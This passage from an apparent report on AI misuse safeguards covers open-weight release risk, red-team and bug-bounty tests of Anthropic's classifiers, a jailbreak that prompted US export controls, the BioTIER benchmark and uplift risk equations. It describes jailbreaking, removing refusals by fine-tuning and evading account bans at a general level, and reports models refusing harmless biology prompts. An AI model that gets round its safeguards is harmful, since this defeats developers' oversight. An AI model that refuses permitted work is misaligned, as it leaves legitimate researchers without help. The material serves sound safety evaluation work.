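In the invented fraud described earlier, removing the model's help at the third step cut the man's expected takings from $24,000 to $6,000. Suppose instead that more firms phoned the real supplier before paying, which cut his chance of success at the fourth step from 25% to 5%. His expected takings would fall to $4,800, even with no change to the model. But persuading thousands of firms to make those calls could be much harder than training a classifier.

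For biological weapons, one such check comes when an attacker tries to obtain material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This lowers the chance that someone with a good plan gets the material to carry it out. Screening takes staff time, particularly when a legitimate researcher's order triggers an alarm, and it fails if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen. The check is also not completely independent of AI, because a capable model might help someone get around it. SecureBio's screening test measures that danger, and an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused on it.

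Other biological measures limit the damage after an attack has begun. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to approved government and allied partners for work on early warning systems, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. Faster detection can stop an outbreak while it is still small, though it does not make an attack less likely. It would also help against a natural epidemic, so it is worth paying for even if the threat from AI turns out to be slight.

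In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair flaws faster. A vendor's update often shows attackers where the flaw was, so firms that haven't installed it are at risk once someone writes an exploit. Suppose an attacker takes 10 days to write one and a firm installs updates after 30, leaving it exposed for 20 days. If a model cuts the attacker's work to 1 day, the exposure grows to 29 days. If the firm also starts installing updates after 3 days, the exposure falls to 2 days, a reduction three times as large as the increase the model caused.

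Anthropic has tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered its Mythos models to selected security teams and software providers before the public could use models of that class. The Next Web reported that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in one month. Finding a flaw protects users only after the vendor fixes it and they install the fix, so finding so many at once may move the bottleneck to the people who write and test updates.

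### What disappears when anyone can download the model

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer no longer controls it. The man who wants to break into the firm can run it on his own or rented computers, without most of the safeguards he faced earlier.

| Safeguard | After download |
|---|---|
| Removal of training data | Still works, but users can add the missing material |
| Trained refusals | Work until someone trains them away |
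| Input and output classifiers | Users can choose not to run them |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Gone |
| Identity checks and account bans | Gone |
| Log review | Gone, because the developer never sees the requests |
| Repair of jailbreaks | Users can keep the old version |
| DNA screening, software updates, bank checks | Unaffected |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add classifiers and monitor accounts, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that some of its members' methods may suit such companies. But an attacker who can run the model himself will avoid that company. A developer considering an open release therefore needs to know what the model could do after someone removes its refusals and trains it further for a harmful purpose.

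In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to estimate the models' worst-case risks using malicious fine-tuning, a method described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the larger of the two models to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web and rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text.

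Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. Gpt-oss may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This was a demanding test, because few criminals could match OpenAI's staff, computers and training methods. But it only estimated what people could do with the methods of 2025. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss that August can still improve it with better training methods or connect it to better tools, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the copy.

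The comparison with o3 also quickly becomes outdated. In June 2026 Anthropic thought Mythos 5's hacking abilities were too dangerous to offer to the public without extra safeguards. By the autumn anyone could download a model with similar abilities, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's test showed that one release in 2025 added little risk, but that result can't be used to judge the stronger models that followed.

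### Filtering data for open models

Filtering training data is especially attractive for open releases because it is the one layer that may survive a determined attempt to retrain the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering material related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on such material.

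The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods applied after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool.

So filtering may remove a model's own knowledge of the subject, but not its ability to explain a document that an attacker has found. A novice who does not know what to look for loses a good deal of help, while someone who has the right papers but cannot interpret them may lose very little. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data. This is one of the Frontier Model Forum's reasons for not relying on filtering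 alone.

### The case for and against open release

The argument for open release is strongest when a similar model is already available. If attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, releasing another model of the same ability adds little risk, and it gives outside researchers a model they can examine in full. Users can keep sensitive data on their own computers and don't depend on a company or government that may withdraw access. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, defenders lost access to them for more than two weeks. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, so a security team in Brazil that wanted a model with few restrictions had good reason to prefer an open one.

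Opponents can answer that small additions accumulate. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the model before the series began (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). The marginal-risk argument also doesn't help a developer whose model would be the best available to download, because no other downloadable model equals it. Nor can a developer undo an open release. Anthropic could turn its classifiers back on for its contractors once it discovered the fault, but a developer that finds a dangerous ability in an open model can only publish a warning.

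Releasing an open model is easier to justify in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and an update can make a known exploit useless, so the case for releasing a model no stronger than those already available is fairly good. In biology, a vaccine or treatment may take months to develop, and the human body has no equivalent of a software update. A developer that wants to release a strong open model therefore has more reason to filter its biology data, even if this makes the model less useful to legitimate researchers, and to run a worst-case test on the filtered model. It has to plan for this early, because the most durable filtering happens before training, when the developer does not yet know exactly what the model will be able to do.

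## How safeguards are tested

A developer that hosts its model can change the safeguards at any time, but it still has to show that they work. A claim such as "our model refuses dangerous requests" is hard to check because it doesn't specify who is asking, how long they keep trying or how much help would be dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute has proposed a five-step procedure for making such claims measurable.

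### The institute's five steps

The developer first states what the safeguards must do. The AI Security Institute suggests starting from the developer's own rules. A rule that "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also say which threat actors it is considering and what it assumes about them. For example, the requirement might be that someone with no training who spends a month of free evenings trying to break into a small firm's network cannot get a working exploit from the model.

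The second step is to describe the safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep people who would misuse the model from using it. Maintenance safeguards, such as a bug bounty, keep the other safeguards working as attackers learn new methods. The institute's procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model.

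The developer then gathers evidence. It can hire a red team, run a fixed set of harmful requests, or have AI systems attack the safeguards automatically. A fixed set is easy to run and repeat, but it shows little about how well the safeguards stop attackers who change their approach when they fail. The institute wants outsiders either to collect some of the evidence or to assess what the developer collected.

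In the fourth step, the developer plans to test again after release, because people will find new jailbreaks. Finally, the developer uses the evidence and the plan to argue that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. The institute recommends showing this argument to outside critics and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

The developer decides how strong the safeguards must be, so it could complete all five steps with a weak requirement. But once the requirement is in writing, outsiders can object that it is too weak. Writing it down before testing also makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that the red team's results were good enough, whatever they were.

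### A red-team test from start to finish

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at the institute, describe how a hypothetical developer could follow these steps. Their threat actor is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts on the misuse case first write a set of harmful requests representing what someone attempting the misuse would need to ask. The developer then pays a red team to get the protected model to answer them. Testers can take the requests in any order and type whatever they like. A grader compares each answer with the one the model gives with its safeguards off, and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (just as helpful). The developer also records how long each tester spends getting around the safeguards.

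Suppose a tester gets no useful answers for 30 hours, then finds a technique that works, and by hour 40 has five answers that score 0.8 each. That is equivalent to 4 full answers out of 10. The timing matters as much as the total, because an attacker who learned the technique from somebody else might need only the last 10 hours.

Developers usually test account bans separately from other safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, it is often impractical to test every safeguard at once. Repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. So in the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds a time penalty. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Some ways of getting past these checks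 are illegal, so experts have to estimate how well those would work.

The adjusted time is

time spent on jailbreaks + (number of bans × time to replace an account)

If the tester above would have been banned six times, and a new account takes 5 hours to obtain, her total rises from 40 hours to 70. If attackers can buy accounts in a few minutes, the bans add almost no time. The developer can use these adjusted times to estimate how many attackers would give up.

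### How a red team differs from real attackers

The test gives a cautious estimate only if the red team is at least as dangerous as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more competent on average than a novice attacker, have comparable resources and are well rewarded for success. They also want the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the ones the developer will use.

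Testers have some advantages over attackers. They don't risk arrest, and they often get feedback. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, participants could see how an automatic grader rated the answers they got from the model. On one question, everyone who succeeded needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice asking about a real weapon has no grader and may not recognise a wrong answer.

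A red team is small and its contract ends. After a model is released, more people try to get past its safeguards, and they can share or sell what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release and to look for jailbreak techniques on social media and black markets. They also suggest that the developer buy any jailbreak a novice could afford.

Even an excellent red team tests only the system it is given. For example, no amount of testing Anthropic's classifiers would have revealed that they were switched off for the company's contractors.

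### Results for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more results from safeguard tests than most developers. In the first large study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten harmful questions. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because of a fault in the software around the classifier.

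The classifiers tested in 3,000 hours of human attacks refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a second version. With it, the model refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and it raised the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The evidence that this version was robust came from automated tests, not from the human attacks.

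The classifiers did worse in the public challenge. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, and four of those people went on to answer all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Across the eight questions, passing answers earned about 69% of the points the unprotected model earned, though people had little reason to improve an answer once it passed. Anthropic pointed out that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had to produce fewer false positives.

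In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026) compared four systems, including the one they considered ready for everyday use. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as the unprotected model's.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
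|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than a twenty-fifth of the older system's computation because its first check reuses calculations that the protected model has already made while writing its answer. This check runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The final system would refuse about 0.05% of requests, which the researchers compare with the 0.38% from 2025. The reduction in refusals is much smaller when compared with the older system as they ran it in this study, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

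The evidence that the final system is also more robust is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average. If such discoveries happen at random, the chance of finding one or none would still be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the old one would have done this well by chance about one time in eight. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some tests, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

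Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with at least half the unprotected model's detail. Nobody in the programme found one for the two-classifier system either, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends heavily on who does the testing.

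A successful attack can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks that had worked on the older classifiers using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The difference between the two attacks is a reason for caution, because attackers may find techniques that reduce performance less.

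How quickly a developer fixes a weakness also matters, because an attacker who needs months of help can use a jailbreak only until it stops working. In May 2025 Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

### Testing for both kinds of error

A safeguard that blocked every question about biology would pass any test of only harmful requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests for false positives. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, each of which had to pass three rounds of expert review. SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly.

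The prompts fall into three tiers. The highest-risk tier has 249 prompts on a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse these for all ordinary users. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss with verified scientists but not with the general public. The remaining 144 are harmless, and a model should answer them for anyone. Many of these cover subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as basic virology or laboratory safety, because that is where a crude safeguard is most likely to refuse a harmless prompt.

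Each model gets every prompt ten times. Three other AI models vote on whether the answer contains what the user asked for, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time. An answer with warnings still counts. The graders do not check whether answers are correct, so a high answer rate shows that a model is willing to help but not that its help would be useful.

Results varied widely across the 52 models. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%, the highest share of any model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly about subjects near the boundary with restricted material. Judging a model therefore requires both its refusal rate on restricted prompts and its answer rate on harmless ones.

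The benchmark also exposed a shared weakness. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one topic, which the researchers kept secret. The four models that refused most reliably made between 42% and 45% of their mistakes on it. One possible explanation is that developers build their classifiers from similar lists of dangerous subjects that omit this topic.

If one developer's model refuses a request, the user can still ask another developer's model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and that adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Access to permissive models matters less if they give worse answers. The best open-weight model in the study, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss, refused 47.1% of prompts.

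BioTIER's prompts are direct requests that don't try to trick the model, so a developer still needs a red team to test how the model responds to someone who persists.

### Changes after release

A system card reports how the safeguards performed around the time of release, but developers can adjust a hosted model's safeguards at any time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, three had changed substantially. SecureBio has since begun regular testing, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports further changes in the autumn.

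| Model | What the score measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Restricted prompts refused | 46% (May) | 74% (July) |
| GPT-5.5 | Restricted prompts refused | 67% (May) | 52% (July) |
| Grok 4.20 | Restricted prompts refused | 80% (May) | 68% (July) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Restricted prompts refused | 95% (May) | 95% (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | Restricted prompts refused | 88.5% (early October) | about 80% (early November) |
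| Claude Opus 5.5 | Harmless prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October) | 56.7% (5 November) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 111 more of the 398 restricted prompts in July than in May. In May the model itself made all the refusals, but by July a separate filter made nearly all of them. Google had apparently added or tightened a classifier. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so stricter safeguards don't necessarily make a model much less useful.

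By contrast, xAI's Grok 4.7 was answering about 34 more restricted prompts by early November than a month before, and a few more harmless ones. By then, its October score overstated its protection.

Claude Opus 5.5 began answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts within a week, while its refusal rate for restricted prompts stayed near 99%. SecureBio links this change to Anthropic's work on reducing false positives. If Anthropic achieved it by narrowing its safety margin, jailbreaks might become more useful to attackers even though the model still refused direct requests. BioTIER could not detect that effect, so only another round of red-teaming could show whether it had occurred.

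### The Fable 5 jailbreak and the export controls

In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model three days after its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described the order as the first of its kind against an AI company.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Before the release, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's cyber safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the requests. But Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief period of testing. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

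On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone that day. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's security concern, and argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model.

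The order followed the Amazon researchers' report on their jailbreak. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and trained its new classifier to block the technique.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days, after what CyberScoop described as weeks of negotiation. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

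Anthropic then promised to give government testers early access to both future models and their safeguards. It also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and published a draft of its severity scale. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing they can't already get from existing tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have scored higher, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

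Anthropic spent the following months reducing false positives from its safeguards. On 7 August it introduced the rewritten biology classifier, which in its tests cut the biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85%. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, the company reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from no longer requiring the classifier to block people who look for software flaws. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

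## Calculating the risk that remains

If a red team takes 40 hours to get past a model's safeguards, the developer can't tell from that figure alone whether the safeguards are strong enough. Forty hours might deter a curious user but barely delay an attacker who has set aside a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore proposed an "uplift model", a set of equations that combines the red team's hours with estimates of the attackers' numbers, persistence and impact to calculate the expected harm per year. They designed it for novice attackers using an AI assistant that the developer hosts.

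### The equations

The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × (average of p(t))

Here a is the number of attempts people make in a year, D is the damage from each success, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t will succeed. The average covers everyone who tries, since some give up after two months and others carry on for most of a year. The developer can measure damage in deaths or in money.

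The developer works out R for three situations, each with its own success curve. The curve p_none applies if the assistant does not exist, p_pre if it exists without safeguards, and p_post if it has them. The uplift that remains after safeguards is

uplift = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains a misprint. It uses p_pre, but the definitions call for p_none. Anyone who copies the equation as printed will subtract the risk of the unprotected assistant and may conclude that releasing the protected one reduces risk.

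Safeguards enter the calculation only as lost time. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and can use Q answers a week. With an unprotected assistant, this takes r/Q weeks. With safeguards, he also spends E(r) weeks getting around them, which the developer estimates from the red team's hours and the delay that account bans cause. He ends up with the same answers and therefore the same chance of success, but he gets there later:

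p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For instance, an attacker who makes 100 requests at 10 a week takes 10 weeks. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 10 weeks, the attacker has the same chance of success after 20 weeks with the protected assistant as after 10 weeks with the unprotected one.

Threat specialists estimate a, D, p_none and how long people would keep trying. They use capability tests to estimate p_pre and Q, and the red team supplies E.

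### An invented example

Suppose people make 10 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Sixty per cent of attackers spend 10 weeks on an attempt, 30% spend 20 and 10% spend 40. The safeguards double the time an attacker needs. An attacker who spends only 5 weeks with the unprotected assistant has no chance of success.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
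|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 40 weeks | 10% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 7 | 41 | 8 |

The last column comes from the column before it. Twenty weeks with safeguards are worth 10 weeks without them, so the chance is 0.1%, and 40 weeks are worth 20, so the chance is 0.5%. The expected deaths for the unprotected assistant are

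10 × 1,000 × (0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 41

The assistant adds 41 − 7 = 34 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 8 − 7 = 1 with them. (The misprinted equation would give 8 − 41 = −33.) All of the remaining uplift comes from the attackers who invest 40 weeks.

If somebody publishes a jailbreak that takes no time to use, E falls to zero. The protected assistant is then as dangerous as the unprotected one, and the uplift returns to 34. Variation in evasion times among attackers also matters. Suppose one attacker in ten gets hold of such a jailbreak and the rest still need twice as long. The uplift is then 0.1 × 34 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.3, and the attackers with the jailbreak account for 3.4 of it. Clymer and colleagues treat E as a range of possible times because a developer who used only the typical red-team member's time would miss most of this risk.

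Very strong safeguards can make the calculated uplift negative. If they quadruple the time an attacker needs, 40 weeks are worth only 10, and the expected deaths fall to 1, below the 7 expected with no assistant. Some attackers might waste months on jailbreaks and do worse as a result. But a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant and go back to his other tools, so his chance of success would not fall below p_none. A cautious developer should therefore use the higher of p_post and p_none, which makes the uplift zero in this case instead of −6.

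The example also depends on how quickly the chance of success grows with time. It assumes that an attacker who loses half his time loses at least three-quarters of his chance of success. If he lost only half his chance, the same safeguards would leave 20.5 expected deaths and an uplift of 13.5. The planning and laboratory trials described earlier cannot show which assumption is more accurate, because each gave participants one fixed period and none measured how success grows over many months.

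### The safety case

An estimate of uplift is useful only if the developer can defend it and keep it up to date. Clymer and colleagues set out the argument as a safety case, in which each claim rests on the claims beneath it. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

- The assistant does not add more than a stated amount of risk.
  - It could add that much risk only by helping novices along one known path to harm.
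  - While the safeguards and the developer's procedures are in place, the risk along that path stays below the limit.
    - The developer will correct the problem within one month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit.
    - The estimates do not understate the risk, either now or a month ahead.
      - The red-team test is at least as demanding as real attacks.
      - The estimated delay from account bans is not too long.
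      - The inputs to the uplift model err on the side of caution.
      - A simulation shows the worst that could happen in the next month if the safeguards suddenly failed.
    - The estimate for a month ahead is below the limit.
  - The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the developer offers the assistant.

The developer states the risk limit as a number, such as expected deaths per year. It does not release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the limit, and it keeps testing after release.

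The one-month repair period is a placeholder for however long a developer would need. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated attackers who begin on random dates. At a chosen point in the simulation, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue at the pace they would have without safeguards. With the inputs the researchers chose, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that reacted within one month would have time to spare.

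The invented example shows why a delay can be tolerable. An attacker who spends 20 weeks with the protected assistant makes 10 weeks' worth of progress. If a free jailbreak works for 4 of those weeks, he makes 12 weeks' worth (16/2 + 4). His chance of success rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%, assuming it grows steadily between the 10-week and 20-week figures. If the jailbreak worked for all 20 weeks, his chance would be 0.5%.

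The simulation leaves out two things that could make a month too long. It assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try to misuse the model, although news of one might encourage them. It also starts the month only when the developer notices the problem, which took Anthropic almost a year in the case of its contractors' unfiltered traffic. Cutting off access is easier than noticing the problem, as Anthropic's same-day suspension of Fable 5 showed.

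That fault also weakens the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support this claim partly by arguing that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards, but Anthropic removed its own safeguards by accident. The BioTIER results suggest that many developers can overlook the same dangerous topic, so the claim about a single path to harm is vulnerable too.

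Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement. Seven of the claims rest directly on evidence. If a reader were 95% sure of each, and her doubts were independent, she would be only about 70% sure that all seven were true (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If one claim were false, the developer would no longer have shown that the assistant is safe, though that would not mean the assistant was dangerous.

### Weak points in the calculation

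Estimated uplift is proportional to both a and D, and nobody knows either value for rare attacks. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true value behind an estimated uplift of 1 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100. The proportion of uplift that safeguards remove is more reliable because a and D cancel out. In the example, safeguards remove 33 of the 34 added deaths, and this proportion, 97%, is the same for any number of attackers. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing two sets of safeguards than for showing that the risk is below a fixed limit.

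Some evidence suggests that experts find the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage especially hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The experts disagreed much more about these quantities than about the chance of success at each step. Part of the difference may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The experts also disagreed more about the quantities when they considered more capable AI. Estimates for biological attacks are probably worse, because there is less data on them than on ransomware, which is a common crime.

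Clymer and colleagues also hold the number of attempts fixed, although an assistant that makes an attack look feasible might tempt more people to try. Suppose attempts in the example double from 10 to 20 a year once the protected assistant is available. Expected deaths are then 16, compared with 7 without the assistant, so the uplift is 9 instead of 1. Using a cautious value of 20 for a in both cases wouldn't account for this, because it would also double expected deaths without the assistant to 14, making the uplift only 2.

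The uplift model also assumes that an assistant affects risk only by changing how much attackers achieve in a given time. In Murray and colleagues' models of nine kinds of cyberattack, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, in proportions that varied by kind of attack. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, and Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact figures for decisions. But if an assistant can help a criminal choose richer victims, D should be higher with the assistant than without.

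Some harms take few requests, and an attacker who wants one working exploit may need only a handful of answers. The invented red-team member described earlier got five useful answers in 40 hours, and a working week is little effort for a program that could earn a criminal thousands of dollars. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to make for such harms. It is also hard to make for harms that happen quickly. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, a developer that took a month to respond would be too late. The researchers leave this problem for future work. The method therefore suits a slow biological project better than many cyberattacks, although developers could most easily check its predictions for cyberattacks.

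Clymer and colleagues want developers to deal with uncertainty by choosing cautious inputs, but the overestimates compound when those inputs are multiplied. If a developer doubles each of five numbers that multiply together, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times too high. A true uplift of 1 would appear as 32, nearly the same as having no safeguards. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Staff who get used to false alarms may also ignore a real one. A developer can reduce the problem by calculating with its best guesses first and adding a single, visible margin at the end.

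### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

Nobody has published real values for all the inputs to Clymer and colleagues' equations. The most detailed attempt to supply similar values for biology is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI. Righetti considered individuals or very small groups who make a virus to start an epidemic, and multiplied six numbers: the number of people with the money and education, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could also carry out the plan without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the probability that a release would cause an epidemic, and the number of people an epidemic would kill.

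He took the numbers from population statistics, past attacks, natural epidemics, interviews and expert forecasts. One source was a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes it as the largest study of expert opinion on the subject.

Righetti then asked what would happen if an AI system without safeguards passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it would have to raise by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus. In the second, it would have to help such people write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory. The table gives his central estimates before and after. The last row is the number of people multiplied by the share who would try.

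| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Implied attempts a year | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2 → 4 |

The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti assumes that willingness to attempt an attack grows with the AI's abilities, which raises the number of attempts from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year. Multiplying his central figures without this increase gives a final risk about two-fifths lower. He rates the evidence on willingness as low, and notes that national security agencies may hold better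 data in private.

His ranges are very wide. The 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%, and its lower end equals his central estimate for a world without AI. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work, and their combined median estimate of expected deaths with AI was 8,000, not far from his 14,000. This agreement is weaker evidence because they had read a draft of his reasoning and some of their ranges for individual inputs did not overlap. Among the six experts alone, the median rose only from 5,000 deaths to 7,000.

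The link to a measurable result is the most useful part of the method, because a developer can run the trial and see whether the 10-point gain appears. It did not appear in Active Site's laboratory trial, but that trial can't rule out a 10-point gain from the models of late 2026.

Righetti deliberately left out safeguards so that decision-makers could see how much a safeguard might be worth. A developer could combine the two methods by starting with Righetti's estimates of attempts, success and damage, then reducing the success rate with Clymer and colleagues' evasion equation. The developer would also need to estimate how success grows with time, which Righetti only outlined.

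### A model for cyberattacks

A more recent calculation, by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applies the same basic arithmetic to cybercrime. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the differences. Then they multiply the total by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model:

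added harm = s × (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The factor s is 1 if anyone can use the model over the internet. It is lower if only vetted customers can, and it may be above 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. In the invented example, safeguards cut the uplift from 34 to 1, so s is about 0.03. An exposure factor is easier to use than an evasion time, but it doesn't show why the uplift fell. Clymer and colleagues' version would show whether attackers gave up after a day or a year.

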